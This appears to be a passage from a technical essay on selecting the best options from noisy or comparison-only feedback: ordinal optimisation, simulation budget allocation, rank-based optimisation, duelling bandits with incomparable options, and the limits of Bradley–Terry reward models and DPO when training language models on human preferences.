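The constants Z₀, ρ, γ and η depend on the shape of the curve and the amount of noise. Using the formula, the table shows how many designs are needed for a 95 per cent chance of including at least 5 of the top 50 when good, middling and bad designs are equally common.

| Range of the noise compared with the range of true performance | Designs to select |
|---|---|
| The same | 65 |
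| Twice as wide | 92 |
| Five times as wide | 121 |
| No information (blind pick) | 180 |

Even very noisy results are therefore useful. The horse race selects by order alone, but the number of designs it has to select also depends on the shape of the curve, which reflects the distances between designs. When the noise is twice as wide as the range of performance, the engineer needs 163 designs if most of them are good and only 40 if most are bad. The few good designs in a mostly bad set stand well apart from the rest, so noise seldom hides them. When most designs are good, noise easily changes their order, although choosing the wrong one also loses less performance.

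Engineers who don't know those distances can use the blind pick as a lower limit. *Ordinal Optimisation for the Gaussian Copula Model* (Chin, Rowe and colleagues, 2019) extends this limit to infinite collections of designs. If the noise is independent of true performance, selecting the designs with the top m results, known as the horse race, has a probability of at least 1 − (1 − α)^m of including one from the best fraction α. Selecting 50 designs therefore gives a probability of at least 0.92 of including one from the best 5 per cent. The independence condition matters when the simulation is only a rough model of reality. For example, a simulator that overrates bad robot controllers could make the horse race worse than picking at random.

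*BOOST* (2025) applies the method to a microgrid, a small local electricity network. It ranks combinations of battery and solar-panel sizes with a simple model, then runs a slower, accurate model on only the top s. It calculates s from the blind-pick formula, which is cautious because the simple model's ranking is somewhat better than a blind pick. Chin and colleagues report larger reductions in computation elsewhere, including about a thousandfold less simulation to estimate how often queues overflow.

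### Dividing the simulation budget

The horse race gives every design the same number of runs, and many of those runs go to clearly bad designs. Suppose layout A earns £1,000 a day more than B and £4,000 a day more than C, and the company can simulate 150 days.

| Days for A, B and C | Chance that B looks better than A | Chance that C looks better than A |
|---|---|---|
| 50, 50, 50 | 0.6% | negligible |
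| 70, 70, 10 | 0.15% | negligible |

Moving 40 days from C to the other two layouts cuts the chance of error to a quarter. In general, a design needs more runs if its average is close to the best one or if its results vary widely. The best design also needs many runs, because every other design must be compared with it.

In 2000, Chun-Hung Chen and colleagues turned this idea into a method called optimal computing budget allocation, which assumes normally distributed results. Peter Glynn and Sandeep Juneja extended the approach to other distributions in 2004. If a fraction pᵢ of n runs goes to design i, the chance of selecting the wrong design falls roughly as exp(−nH), where H depends on the fractions. *Selecting the best system and multi-armed bandits* (Glynn and Juneja, 2018) describes how to choose the fractions that maximise H.

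To calculate H, an engineer needs to know the distributions of the results, including which design is best. In practice, a program divides the simulation into rounds, treats its current estimates as correct, and updates them after each round. The final selection uses only the order of the estimates, but the program needs their values to decide how many runs to give each design.

### Why a guarantee needs limits on size

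If the chance of error falls exponentially and is at most exp(−nI) after n runs, then n = log(1/δ)/I runs guarantee an error rate of at most δ. But the rate I depends on the unknown distributions, and Glynn and Juneja prove that estimating it from the runs can't provide this guarantee in general.

Suppose a procedure must keep its chance of error below δ for every set of designs in some class whenever the best average exceeds the others by a known amount. If the class contains all light-tailed distributions with no upper limit, the procedure needs an infinite number of runs on average for any δ below one half.

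A very rare, very large result can change an average without appearing in the data. Suppose layout A earns on average £1,000 a day more than layout B. Another layout, B′, behaves like B except for a one-in-a-million chance each day of a profit of around £2 billion. This raises its average by about £2,000 a day, so B′ is better than A. A procedure that guarantees a low error rate must choose A over B but B′ over A, even though the data from B and B′ can look the same.

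The number of runs it needs depends on how easily data can distinguish B from B′. Statisticians measure this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, written H(B | B′), which is the average evidence that one result from B provides against B′. The average number of runs of B must be at least

log(1/2.4δ) / H(B | B′)

In the example, the divergence is at most about one millionth, so the procedure needs at least 2.1 million simulated days on average for an error rate of 5 per cent. If the windfall is a thousand times rarer and a thousand times larger, it needs at least 2.1 billion days. If profits have no upper limit, the number of days needed can be arbitrarily large.

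This is consistent with Dai's result. For any particular pair of light-tailed designs, the chance of error still falls exponentially, but without further assumptions nobody can tell how many runs are enough.

A known limit on the results restores the guarantee. If every result lies between 0 and b, and the best of d designs leads by at least ε, it is enough to run each design

(2b²/ε²) × log((d − 1)/δ)

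times and choose the one with the highest average. A weaker assumption also works, such as a known limit c on the average of the squared results. The engineer replaces every result above a suitable cap with the cap itself, which limits the influence of rare windfalls. For results that are never negative, (2c²/ε⁴) × log((d − 1)/δ) runs of each design are then enough. The table applies these formulas to two layouts that differ by at least £1,000, with a 5 per cent limit on the chance of error.

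| What the company knows about daily profit | Sufficient days for each layout |
|---|---|
| It is normal with a standard deviation of £2,000 | 22 |
| It lies between £0 and £20,000 | about 2,400 |
| It is never negative, and its square averages at most 125 million | about 94,000 |
| It is light-tailed and has no upper limit | no finite number |

Such limits are often easy to find. A warehouse, for example, can't sell more than it holds. But these limits concern the size of profits, so even a guarantee about order depends on information about size.

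Choosing by a quantile instead of an average does not avoid the problem. Glynn and Juneja show that a quantile can jump when a tiny probability moves from one group of results to another. The company could instead count how often each layout beats the other. Each comparison scores only 0 or 1, so this would require no limit on profits, but the layout that wins more often may not have the higher average profit.

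### Selecting several designs

A company may want to test several layouts in real warehouses, so it needs the best k designs instead of one. Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *A Simple and General Approach to top-k Selection*, judge such a selection by its opportunity cost, which is the total value of the true top k minus the total value of the designs selected. Suppose four designs are worth 10, 9, 8.9 and 3, and the company selects two. The opportunity cost is 0.1 if it selects those worth 10 and 8.9, and 6 if it selects those worth 10 and 3. Under a more common measure, the probability of correct selection, both choices are equally wrong.

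The method keeps a probability distribution for the true average of each design, based on prior assumptions and the results so far. In each round, it sets a cut-off between the top k and the rest, for example so that the expected number of designs above it is k. It then allocates the next batch of runs according to how likely each design is to be on the wrong side of the cut-off and how far from it the design might be. Designs well above or below the cut-off receive few runs.

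Goldberger and Rudi prove that one version of the method reduces the expected opportunity cost exponentially, at no less than half the best rate that any sampling rule can achieve. An engineer would therefore eventually need at most about twice as many runs as with the best rule. The proof assumes that the engineer knows the type of distribution each design's results follow, and that the possible averages are bounded. In a test with 20 evenly spaced designs and k = 5, the method reached 57 per cent of the best rate. It used 83 per cent of its runs on the fifth and sixth designs, which are the hardest to place on the correct side of the cut-off.

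They also compared the method with existing ones in 48 simulated settings. Each of the four strongest existing methods had a probability of correct selection at least 5 per cent lower in some settings, and none was more than 0.2 per cent better in any. The tests also varied batch size, which matters when a company runs many simulations at once. As batches grew from 1 to 10 per cent of the budget, the new method's probability of correct selection fell by up to 12 per cent, compared with up to 29 per cent for an existing method designed for batches. These tests used the same types of distribution that the method assumed, so they do not show how well it works when the engineer has chosen the wrong type.

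The half-rate guarantee applies to the error the engineer should expect after seeing a particular set of results, not to how often the method would choose wrongly if the engineer repeated the experiment many times. Goldberger and Rudi point out that, for this second kind of error, no single sampling rule can generally guarantee a fixed fraction of the best rate on every problem.

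## Searching with comparisons only

Ordinal optimisation selects warehouse layouts by their order, but the simulator still gives every layout a profit figure. Sometimes nobody can supply such figures. *Adapting Zeroth Order Algorithms for Comparison-Based Optimization* (Slavin, 2022) gives the example of people walking in a powered exoskeleton, who can say which of two gaits they prefer much more reliably than they can score either one. An exoskeleton's settings also vary continuously, so an engineer has no fixed list of designs to rank and has to start from one setting and use the wearer's answers to find better ones.

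A comparison oracle takes two candidates and returns the better one. Slavin also defines a noisy version, which gives the right answer with a fixed probability, such as 70 per cent. Repeating the comparison and taking the majority answer can make errors rare, but halving the oracle's advantage over a coin toss roughly quadruples the number of repetitions needed.

*Zeroth-Order Optimization Meets Human Feedback* (Tang, Rybin and Chang, 2023) defines an (m, k)-ranking oracle as one that takes m candidates and returns the best k in order. A comparison oracle is the case where m = 2 and k = 1. A wearer who ranks her three favourite gaits out of five settles nine of the ten pairwise comparisons, all except the one between the two gaits she leaves out.

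### From answers to a direction

Suppose the exoskeleton has two settings, step length and step duration. The wearer's comfort rises fastest in the direction (0.8, 0.6), or 0.8 units more length for every 0.6 units more duration. The engineer doesn't know this, so he tries pairs of small, opposite changes and asks the wearer which change in each pair feels better. A program would normally choose the changes at random, but this example uses evenly spaced ones to keep the arithmetic simple.

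| Change | Opposite change | Change she prefers |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (0.7, 0.7) | (−0.7, −0.7) | (0.7, 0.7) |
| (0, 1) | (0, −1) | (0, 1) |
| (−0.7, 0.7) | (0.7, −0.7) | (0.7, −0.7) |

The average of the last column is (0.6, 0.25), which points about 22 degrees from the length axis. The best direction is 37 degrees from that axis. Averaging works because the parts of the preferred changes that lie along the best direction add up, while the parts at right angles to it tend to cancel. Here the four answers show only that the best direction lies between 0 and 45 degrees, and the average points to the middle of that range.

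The wearer would give the same answers if her comfort rose ten times as fast, so their average indicates a direction but not how steeply comfort rises. The engineer needs another way to decide how far to move. Tang and colleagues suggest offering her the current setting and a series of shorter and shorter steps from it in the estimated direction, and asking which is best. If she picks the current setting, none of those steps is an improvement.

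More settings make the search slower. With d settings, a random change typically has only about 1/√d of its length along the best direction. For 10,000 settings that is about 1 per cent, so the program needs many comparisons before the parts of these changes in other directions cancel out.

### Increasing transformations make no difference

CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) draws candidates from a normal distribution around its current point and ranks them by objective value. It moves the centre to a weighted average of the best candidates, with weights that depend only on rank, and stretches the distribution in directions that have recently produced good candidates. An increasing transformation of the objective values, such as taking their logarithms, leaves the ranking unchanged, so CMA-ES makes the same moves if the random draws are the same.

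Scheinberg and Xiong (2026), in *Function-free Optimization via Comparison Oracles*, prove that every algorithm that uses only comparisons makes the same comparisons before and after an increasing transformation of the function. The first comparison has the same result in both cases, so the algorithm makes the same second comparison, and so on. Slavin's test is that a method qualifies if it uses values only to sort a finite list or to pick the smallest item. A method that estimates a slope from the difference between two values fails the test.

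The usual assumptions about the objective can therefore be misleading. The distance from the best setting is convex, or bowl-shaped, while the logarithm of one plus that distance is not. A comparison-based search behaves identically on both because they rank settings in the same order. However, this invariance does not make a method fast. Slavin found that CMA-ES progressed more slowly on three simple functions of 200 variables than gradientless descent, which searches at several distances from the current point and keeps the best result.

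### Two algorithms that learn from rankings

Tang and colleagues' algorithm, ZO-RankSGD, repeats four steps:

1. Apply m random changes to the current point.
2. Ask for the best k results in order.
3. For every pair whose order is now known, subtract the worse change from the better one, and average these differences.
4. Move a short distance in the direction of the average.

On average, a ranking gives the same direction as a single comparison but with less random error. If the judge names only the winner, testing more candidates cannot remove all of the error, because every difference contains the same winning change. Tang and colleagues' bound on this part of the error shrinks in proportion to 1/k, where k is the number of candidates the judge ranks, so the judge must also rank more of them.

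Tang and colleagues prove that after T rounds, the smallest slope the algorithm has met is on average at most a constant times √(d/T), where d is the number of settings. Halving this bound takes four times as many rounds, and keeping it the same with twice as many settings takes twice as many rounds. The slope can also be small at a point that is only the best in its neighbourhood. In theory, very small changes work best, but people can't tell nearly identical candidates apart, so Tang and colleagues recommend the smallest changes a judge can still distinguish. They used the method to improve pictures from the image generator Stable Diffusion, with people ranking several variants in each round, and report much more detail after a few rounds.

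Ye (2025), in *Explicit and Non-asymptotic Query Complexities of Rank-Based Zeroth-order Algorithm*, replaces the third step with a simpler one. The algorithm averages the changes that produced the best quarter of results and subtracts the average of those that produced the worst quarter. Computing time then grows with the number of candidates rather than its square. Costs may also depend on chance, as long as all the candidates in a round face the same random conditions, and the goal is the lowest average cost. Ye gives two bounds on the number of queries, up to a constant factor:

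- dLG² / (μ²ε) if the objective is strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards everywhere by at least μ
- dLG² / ε² to reach a nearly flat point if the objective may have several valleys

Here L limits how quickly the slope can change, G² is an upper limit on the average squared slope, and ε is the permitted error. Both bounds are proportional to d and match the best known bounds for methods that use values. Ye concludes that order alone is enough to match the efficiency of those methods.

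That conclusion needs a qualification, because a ranking shows which setting has the lower cost on a given day but not how steeply the cost changes. Suppose raising a setting by one unit adds 1 to the cost on nine days out of ten and subtracts 12 on the tenth. The average effect is 0.9 − 1.2 = −0.3, so the setting should go up. If the tenth day subtracts only 8, the average effect is +0.1 and the setting should go down. The rankings are the same in both cases, with the lower setting ranked better on nine days out of ten. To find the lowest average in both cases, an algorithm needs step sizes that reflect each day's steepness, which the rankings do not show. The inspectors' grades for the repair robot raised the same difficulty.

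Not having objective values is a disadvantage even when nothing is random. Scheinberg and Xiong note that the direct-search methods with reasonable guarantees accept a step only if it lowers the objective by a sufficient amount, which cannot be determined from an order alone. Versions that use only comparisons have much weaker guarantees, with worst-case running times that grow exponentially.

### When a full ranking is worth more than signs

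Curvature cancels when the two settings being compared are on opposite sides of the current one. If comfort falls off equally on both sides, the fall-off does not affect which side is better. Curvature may not cancel in comparisons between settings from different pairs, so many methods discard them. Pan, Xia and Chan (2026) show how to use some of these comparisons safely in *When Do Rankings Beat Signs?*.

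Suppose the wearer tries four gaits and ranks them from best to worst: longer steps, slower steps, faster steps, shorter steps. Let a and b be the direct effects of step length and duration on comfort, and let p and q be their curvature effects, where p is the same for longer and shorter steps and q is the same for slower and faster steps.

- Longer beats slower, so a + p > b + q.
- Faster beats shorter, so −b + q > −a + p, which rearranges to a − p > b − q.

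Adding the two gives a > b, whatever p and q are. The best direction therefore lies within 45 degrees of the length axis. In the earlier example, the wearer needed eight gaits to narrow the range that far. If longer steps had beaten slower ones but shorter steps had also beaten faster ones, curvature might have explained both results, and the comparison would have shown nothing about a and b.

Pan and colleagues calculate how much this reduces the number of evaluations when all the feedback comes in one round. A method that uses only the signs from opposite pairs needs a number of evaluations proportional to d/ε to find the best direction to within an angle ε. With reversed comparisons like these, d + √(d/ε) evaluations are enough, ignoring logarithmic factors. For 10,000 settings and an angle of 0.0001 radians, these formulas give 100 million and 20,000 evaluations, respectively.

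The saving requires differences in curvature between directions to be small compared with the slope. Strong curvature does no harm if it is equal in every direction, because it then shifts every candidate's value by the same amount. Pan and colleagues prove that if curvature is not limited relative to the slope, even complete rankings improve on signs by at most a constant factor in the worst case.

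They also fitted two regression models, with 6 and 9 parameters, to data on aerofoil noise and concrete strength. Each method had at most 16 rounds of feedback and 489 or 681 evaluations. The remaining error of the method with reversed comparisons was 37 and 65 per cent of ZO-RankSGD's, and 7 and 22 per cent of CMA-ES's. Using every comparison in the ranking did not clearly improve the results further. When Pan and colleagues removed the limit on rounds, CMA-ES used about the same number of evaluations over 54 and 68 rounds and reached about a twentieth of the full-ranking method's error. Full rankings are therefore most useful when each round is slow, for example if the wearer has to return to the laboratory.

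### An order with no function behind it

Tang and colleagues, Ye, and Pan and colleagues all assume that a numerical objective exists, even if nobody can observe it. Scheinberg and Xiong start from the preference relation itself, which they assume is complete and transitive. They also assume that the oracle never makes a mistake. For any two points, the oracle reports that the first is better, that the second is better, or that they tie, with no option for incomparable points.

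Their algorithm looks for the direction at right angles to the curve of combinations of settings that tie with the current one. When there are two settings, it can use the earlier answers to choose each comparison, which halves the range of possible directions every time. Eight answers narrow the range to 1.4 degrees, compared with 22.5 degrees for eight evenly spaced pairs. When there are d settings, the algorithm finds d − 1 directions that run almost along the surface of tied combinations and takes the direction at right angles to them all. It needs on the order of d log(d/ε) comparisons to be accurate to within ε, and Scheinberg and Xiong prove that no method can do much better.

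Since comparisons give no values, the measure of success is the distance between the best setting and the nearest setting that ties with the current one. Reducing this distance to ε takes on the order of dD²/ε² comparisons, ignoring logarithmic factors, where D is the initial distance to the best setting. The proof also requires that the curves of tied settings are smooth, and that if two settings are each at least as good as x, any mixture of them is too. Methods of this type can need D²/ε² steps even with exact directions, and working out each direction from comparisons adds a factor of about d.

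The method would not work for preferences that leave some options incomparable. Suppose the wearer cares about comfort and speed, and prefers a change only if it improves one without harming the other. The better changes from the current setting then form a wedge, and the worse ones form an opposite wedge, with incomparable changes on either side. No single curve forms the boundary between better and worse, so no single direction is at right angles to that boundary.

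### Tuning language models by comparison

*ComPO* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies a comparison oracle to language models. The data are pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. A common training method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), increases the likelihood of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. Both likelihoods can still fall, and the lost probability may go to a third response. For example, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" can make "Yes" more likely. Chen and colleagues link this problem to pairs in which the model assigns the two responses similar likelihoods.

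ComPO compares versions of the model with slightly different weights. Its oracle counts a new version as better only if the preferred response becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely. All other changes count as "not better", including those that raise or lower both likelihoods. The oracle therefore does not distinguish a worse version from an incomparable one.

This creates a problem for the theorem that supports the method. Chen and colleagues assume a numerical objective that is lower for one version than another exactly when the oracle would call it better. Consider three versions with these log-likelihoods:

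| Version | Preferred response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| A | −10 | −10 |
| A+ | −9 | −11 |
| B | −5 | −5 |

A+ is better than A, but B is neither better nor worse than either. The objective would have to give B the same value as both A and A+, while giving A+ a lower value than A. This is impossible because if A and A+ both have the same value as B, they have the same value as each other, which is also why sweetening distinguishes a gap from a tie. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to any model that can reach three such versions.

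The practical version of ComPO, which does not depend on the theorem, perturbs only the weights in the model's output layer, 1,600 or 1,800 times per step, and averages the signed perturbations. It sets small entries of the average to zero, and skips the step if too few perturbations were better. Chen and colleagues first trained each model with DPO on the pairs with clearly different likelihoods, then ran ComPO on just 100 of the remaining pairs. In each cell of the table, the first figure is for DPO on all the data and the second is for DPO followed by ComPO.

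| Model | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base-7B | 9.7%, 11.7% | 2.9%, 3.2% | 5.79, 5.77 |
| Mistral-Instruct-7B | 24.1%, 26.2% | 14.4%, 10.5% | 5.86, 7.69 |
| Llama-3-Base-8B | 4.1%, 5.4% | 12.1%, 12.1% | 6.23, 6.44 |
| Llama-3-Instruct-8B | 32.6%, 35.8% | 22.9%, 23.1% | 7.93, 8.05 |

The first two benchmarks measure how often a model's responses beat those of a reference model, and MT-Bench scores conversations out of 10. The gains on AlpacaEval 2 are consistent but modest, and the figures for ComPO come from the best of five trials. Chen and colleagues suggest that Mistral-Instruct did worse on Arena-Hard because that benchmark does not penalise length, and ComPO had shortened the average response length from 513 to 468. They also added ComPO to SimPO, a variant of DPO. For Gemma-2-9B, this raised the length-adjusted win rate on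 AlpacaEval 2 from 60.4 to 62.4 per cent and left the Arena-Hard result unchanged at 61.1 per cent.

### When the options may be incomparable

If the exoskeleton wearer tosses a coin whenever two gaits are incomparable, averaging her answers can still work for a while. Changes that improve both comfort and speed add up, and the coin tosses tend to cancel. Once no small change improves one without harming the other, every answer is a coin toss and the search moves at random. The engineer can't tell from these answers whether the gaits are incomparable or almost equally good.

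*Bandits Dueling on Partially Ordered Sets* (Audiffren and Ralaivola, 2017) addresses this problem for a finite list of options. In a duelling bandit problem, a program repeatedly chooses two options to compare, and the result of each comparison is partly random. The usual aim is to find the best option. When some options are incomparable, there may be several that no other option beats, and the aim is to find all of them.

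An earlier version of the paper, *Decoy Bandits Dueling on a Poset* (2016), uses the example of recommending films to new customers. A documentary and a horror film may be incomparable, and Audiffren and Ralaivola assume that each then wins half of their duels. But a film only slightly better than another may win 50.1 per cent of the time. Distinguishing that from an even split takes about a million duels, and smaller differences take more, so no fixed number of duels is enough for every pair.

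Their solution is to add a decoy, a slightly worse copy of an option, such as the same film at a lower resolution. Let A′ and B′ be decoys of A and B, each of which loses to its original at least 60 per cent of the time.

| Duel | A is very slightly better than B | A and B are incomparable |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | A wins 50.1% | A wins 50% |
| A against B′ | A wins at least 60% | A wins 50% |

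The program also compares B with A′, in case B is the better film. If neither original clearly beats the other's decoy, the program concludes that the films are incomparable. This is the sweetening test with one option made worse instead of better. Audiffren and Ralaivola's formula gives about 1,750 comparisons for a 5 per cent chance of error, or about 175,000 if the decoys lost only 51 per cent of the time.

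A decoy can also be too bad. A film shown at 32 by 24 pixels is unwatchable and loses to films of every genre, so the test would treat incomparable films as comparable. The assumption of a fair coin is another weakness, because if 60 per cent of viewers happen to choose comedies over documentaries, the method ranks the comedies higher.

Their algorithm, UnchainedBandits, postpones the expensive test. It begins with ordinary duels, which remove options that clearly lose to another, and looks for smaller differences in each round. In the last round it uses decoys to compare the options that remain. With probability at least 1 − δ, it finds exactly the set of undominated options after at most a constant times

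K × width × log(NK²/δ) / Δ²

comparisons. K is the number of options, N is the number of rounds, and Δ is the decoys' disadvantage (0.1 in the example). The width is the size of the largest group of mutually incomparable options, which is 1 if the order is complete. Without decoys, the algorithm can guarantee only a set that contains every undominated option and perhaps some that are slightly worse.

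Audiffren and Ralaivola also ran the algorithm on 159 films from the MovieLens database, settling each duel by the ratings of a random user who had rated both films. It selected *Pulp Fiction*, *Fight Club*, *The Shawshank Redemption*, *The Godfather* and the fifth *Star Wars* episode. The five films with the highest average ratings included three of these and the sequel to *The Godfather*. They regard the greater variety of genres in the algorithm's selection as a sign that the method works. But they couldn't add decoys to existing data, so the selected films may be almost equally popular rather than incomparable.

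The problem becomes much easier if judges can say two options are incomparable. A program can then gather options that are all comparable with one another, find the best of them with an ordinary duelling method, discard everything comparable with that winner, and repeat with the rest. Audiffren and Ralaivola find that this procedure, which needs no decoys, performs nearly as well as a search through a complete order.

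## What is lost when every comparison must have a winner

Developers who train language models on human judgements usually make a judge pick one of two replies to the same prompt, and seldom let the judge answer that the two are incomparable. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these choices to build a reward model, which gives each reply a numerical score, and then train the language model to write replies that score highly. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) argues that this procedure is flawed from the start, because judges sometimes have no preference to report.

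### From choices to scores

Most reward models rely on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each reply i has a score rᵢ, and the chance that a judge picks i over j depends only on the difference between two scores:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(rᵢ − rⱼ))

Two replies with equal scores each win half the time. A reply that scores 1 point higher has a 73 per cent chance of winning, and one that scores 2 points higher has an 88 per cent chance. The standard training method, described in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), searches for the scores that make the judges' actual choices most likely. Adding 10 to every score changes none of the chances of winning, so a score means nothing on its own. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore warns against treating a reward model as an absolute measure.

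The formula can also be used in reverse, to convert a win rate into a difference in score. If A beats B in 73 per cent of comparisons and B beats C equally often, A scores 1 higher than B and 2 higher than C. The result is a cardinal scale, even though the judges only said which reply was better.

The distances come from the judges' inconsistency. If judges always picked the better reply, A would beat B every time whether it was slightly better or far better, and the choices would reveal only an order. The Bradley–Terry formula assumes that a judge adds a random amount to her utility for each reply and picks the reply with the higher total. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) explains that these random amounts are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, with the same spread for every reply. A different curve gives different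 distances. A reply that wins 99.9 per cent of the time is 6.3 times as far ahead as one that wins 75 per cent if the noise is Gumbel, but only 4.6 times as far ahead if it is normally distributed.

### An even split

Suppose a user asks a language model whether to leave a legal career to play the clarinet. Reply A is frank about money, and reply B is encouraging. Half of a large group of judges rank A far above B, and the other half do the reverse. Reply A+ is reply A with one clumsy sentence fixed. In a direct comparison, 90 per cent of the judges choose A+ over A, and the rest miss the difference. But the fix is too small to change whether anyone prefers frankness or encouragement, so A+ and B still split the judges evenly.

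| Comparison | Judges' choices | Prediction if nobody has compared A+ with B | Prediction if the data include all three pairs equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | A wins 50% | 50% | 36% |
| A+ against A | A+ wins 90% | 90% | 76% |
| A+ against B | A+ wins 50% | 90% | 64% |

In the third column, the model scores A and B equally and A+ above A, so it must also score A+ above B. The extra data in the last column don't solve the problem, because no three scores fit all three results, and the best-fitting scores get every pair wrong.

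*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) introduces a test for such cases based on log-odds, the logarithm of a reply's chance of winning divided by its chance of losing. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the log-odds of A+ over A, A over B and B over A+ must add up to zero. Here they are 2.2, 0 and 0, so the test fails. A failed test shows that no set of scores fits the choices, but it doesn't show why.

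The scores also lose the strength of each judge's preference. Suppose 40 per cent of judges put A ahead of B by 10 units, and 60 per cent put B ahead by 3. A leads by 2.2 units on average, but B wins about 57 per cent of the comparisons and so gets the higher score. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that nobody can recover the average reward from the anonymous choices of a mixed group. It also shows that, for such a group, direct preference optimisation (DPO) ranks the replies by Borda count.

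### Which further question would help

An even split between A and B could mean that every judge considers them equally good, that every judge has a gap and picks at random, or that the group is divided. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out exactly what forced choices leave open. For each judge, they take the probability that she would choose A minus the probability that she would choose B. They then define three quantities:

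- μ, the average of these differences across judges
- τ, their variance, which measures lasting disagreement between judges
- α, the share of answers in which a judge has no strict preference

If a judge without a strict preference tosses a fair coin, A wins a share (1 + μ)/2 of the comparisons, so anonymous forced choices determine only μ. The other two quantities, α and τ, can take any values that satisfy α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ². For example, if A wins 70 per cent of the time, μ is 0.4, and anywhere from 0 to 60 per cent of the answers may be coin tosses. More data of the same kind would not narrow that range.

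Other questions can. The table shows what each would reveal about an even split between A and B.

| Reason for the even split | A+ against B | The same judge, asked about A and B again | Share who decline to choose, if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every judge is indifferent | A+ wins about 90% | Changes her answer half the time | All, because of a tie |
| Every judge has a gap | Even split | Changes her answer half the time | All, because they can't compare |
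| The group is divided | Even split | Keeps her answer | None |

A sweetened option thus shows whether the judges are indifferent. Telling a gap from a divided group requires asking the same judge twice or letting her decline to choose. Saravanan and colleagues prove that τ is twice the difference between how often two judges disagree and how often one judge disagrees with herself. In the divided group these rates are 50 per cent and zero, so τ is 1. If everyone tosses a coin, both rates are 50 per cent and τ is 0. Letting judges decline measures α directly, but the data distinguish ties from gaps only if judges have separate buttons for "equally good" and "cannot compare".

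For the same accuracy, the guarantee needs 16 times as many repeated pairs of answers as answers with an option to decline. The method was tested only on synthetic data, with three kinds of query, which called for averaging out noise, tailoring replies to different users, or asking for more information. All three kinds had the same win rates, and a rule based on 512 forced choices per query did little better than guessing which kind a query was. Adding up to 64 repeated pairs and 64 answers with an option to decline allowed it to identify all three kinds reliably, but neither addition was enough alone.

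Repeated questions are less reliable with real people. The proof assumes that a judge's second answer doesn't depend on her first, but she may remember what she said. She may also settle every gap by habit, such as choosing the shorter reply, and so appear to have a firm preference. Lasting disagreement between judges doesn't always reflect different values either. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that two judges may each answer consistently but disagree because one takes "helpful" to mean informative and the other takes it to mean emotionally supportive.

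### A gap that looks like noise

Benavoli and colleagues show how a perfectly rational judge can seem error-prone when she has to choose. They suppose she has two utility functions and, when forced to compare, combines them with weights that vary from one comparison to the next. For the law graduate with the sealed envelopes, one function gives the law job (A) 10 and the orchestra place (B) 4, and the other reverses those scores. Both give A+ 1 more than A. If every weighting is equally likely, she picks A over B half the time and A+ over B 58 per cent of the time, but she always picks A+ over A.

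An observer who assumes she has a single utility function would attribute her changes of mind to noise. This noise is large when her two functions disagree and absent when they agree. The Bradley–Terry formula, however, has the same noise in every comparison.

The mistake matters when a machine has to decide whether to consult someone. In a model that Benavoli and colleagues study, a robot can act on a person's behalf, do nothing, or let her decide. If the robot is certain of its estimate of her utility and believes that her choices are noisy, it expects her to add only errors, so it never consults her. If she can report that options are incomparable, her other choices no longer look noisy, and consulting her is never dominated.

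### Cycles are not gaps

Some researchers have dropped the assumption that one set of scores explains every choice. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) uses a preference model that takes two replies and predicts the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. This model can represent cycles, where A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A. Every pair in a cycle still has a winner, so a cycle is different from a gap, where a pair has no winner.

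When preferences form a cycle, no reply in it is best, so Munos and colleagues define the goal as a game. Each player submits a policy for writing replies, and the payoff is the chance that a judge prefers that player's reply. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a policy with at least an even chance of winning against any other policy. During training, the language model's reward for each reply is the predicted chance that it beats an opponent's reply. In their main method, Nash-MD, the opponent is a blend of the current model and the one that training started from.

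Their example has three replies, X, Y and Z, and three types of judge. The first type prefers Y to X, the second prefers X to Z, and the third prefers Z to Y. Each type splits evenly on the other two pairs. If the types are equally common, Y beats X, X beats Z and Z beats Y, each two thirds of the time.

| Shares of the three types | Policy from a reward model | Nash equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 32%, 34%, 34% | always X | X 34%, Y 34%, Z 32% |
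| 36%, 32%, 32% | always Y | X 32%, Y 32%, Z 36% |

A small change in the population completely changes the reward model's policy but barely affects the equilibrium.

In the same paper, the researchers trained models to summarise text and had another language model, PaLM 2 Large, judge the summaries. The best version of Nash-MD beat a model trained by ordinary RLHF in about 60 per cent of comparisons. They did not intend this as evidence that their method is better, since the two approaches relied on different kinds of learned model and they had not tuned the settings for each.

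The judges in the example also seem to have gaps in their preferences. The first type prefers Y to X but splits evenly between Z and X and between Z and Y, which is the sign of a gap in the sweetening test. A preference model can record this pattern, although no set of Bradley–Terry scores can. But the model can't record a gap as such, because Munos and colleagues require the two replies' chances of being preferred to add up to 1, so a tie, a gap and a divided group all appear as one half.

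The game nevertheless handles the clarinet replies better than a reward model does. A loses to A+ and has no advantage over B, so no equilibrium includes it, while A+, B and any mixture of the two are all equilibria. A group with gaps in its preferences or divided opinions has no common reason to reject A+ or B. In practice, training also penalises the model for moving away from its starting point, which leaves only one equilibrium. If the penalty is small, the shares of A+ and B in that equilibrium depend mainly on how often the original model wrote each, because the judges' comparisons don't favour either.

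*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) replaces the game with a Markov chain on a weighted graph of the comparisons. This also preserves cycles, but every comparison in the data still has a winner.

### The case for forcing a choice

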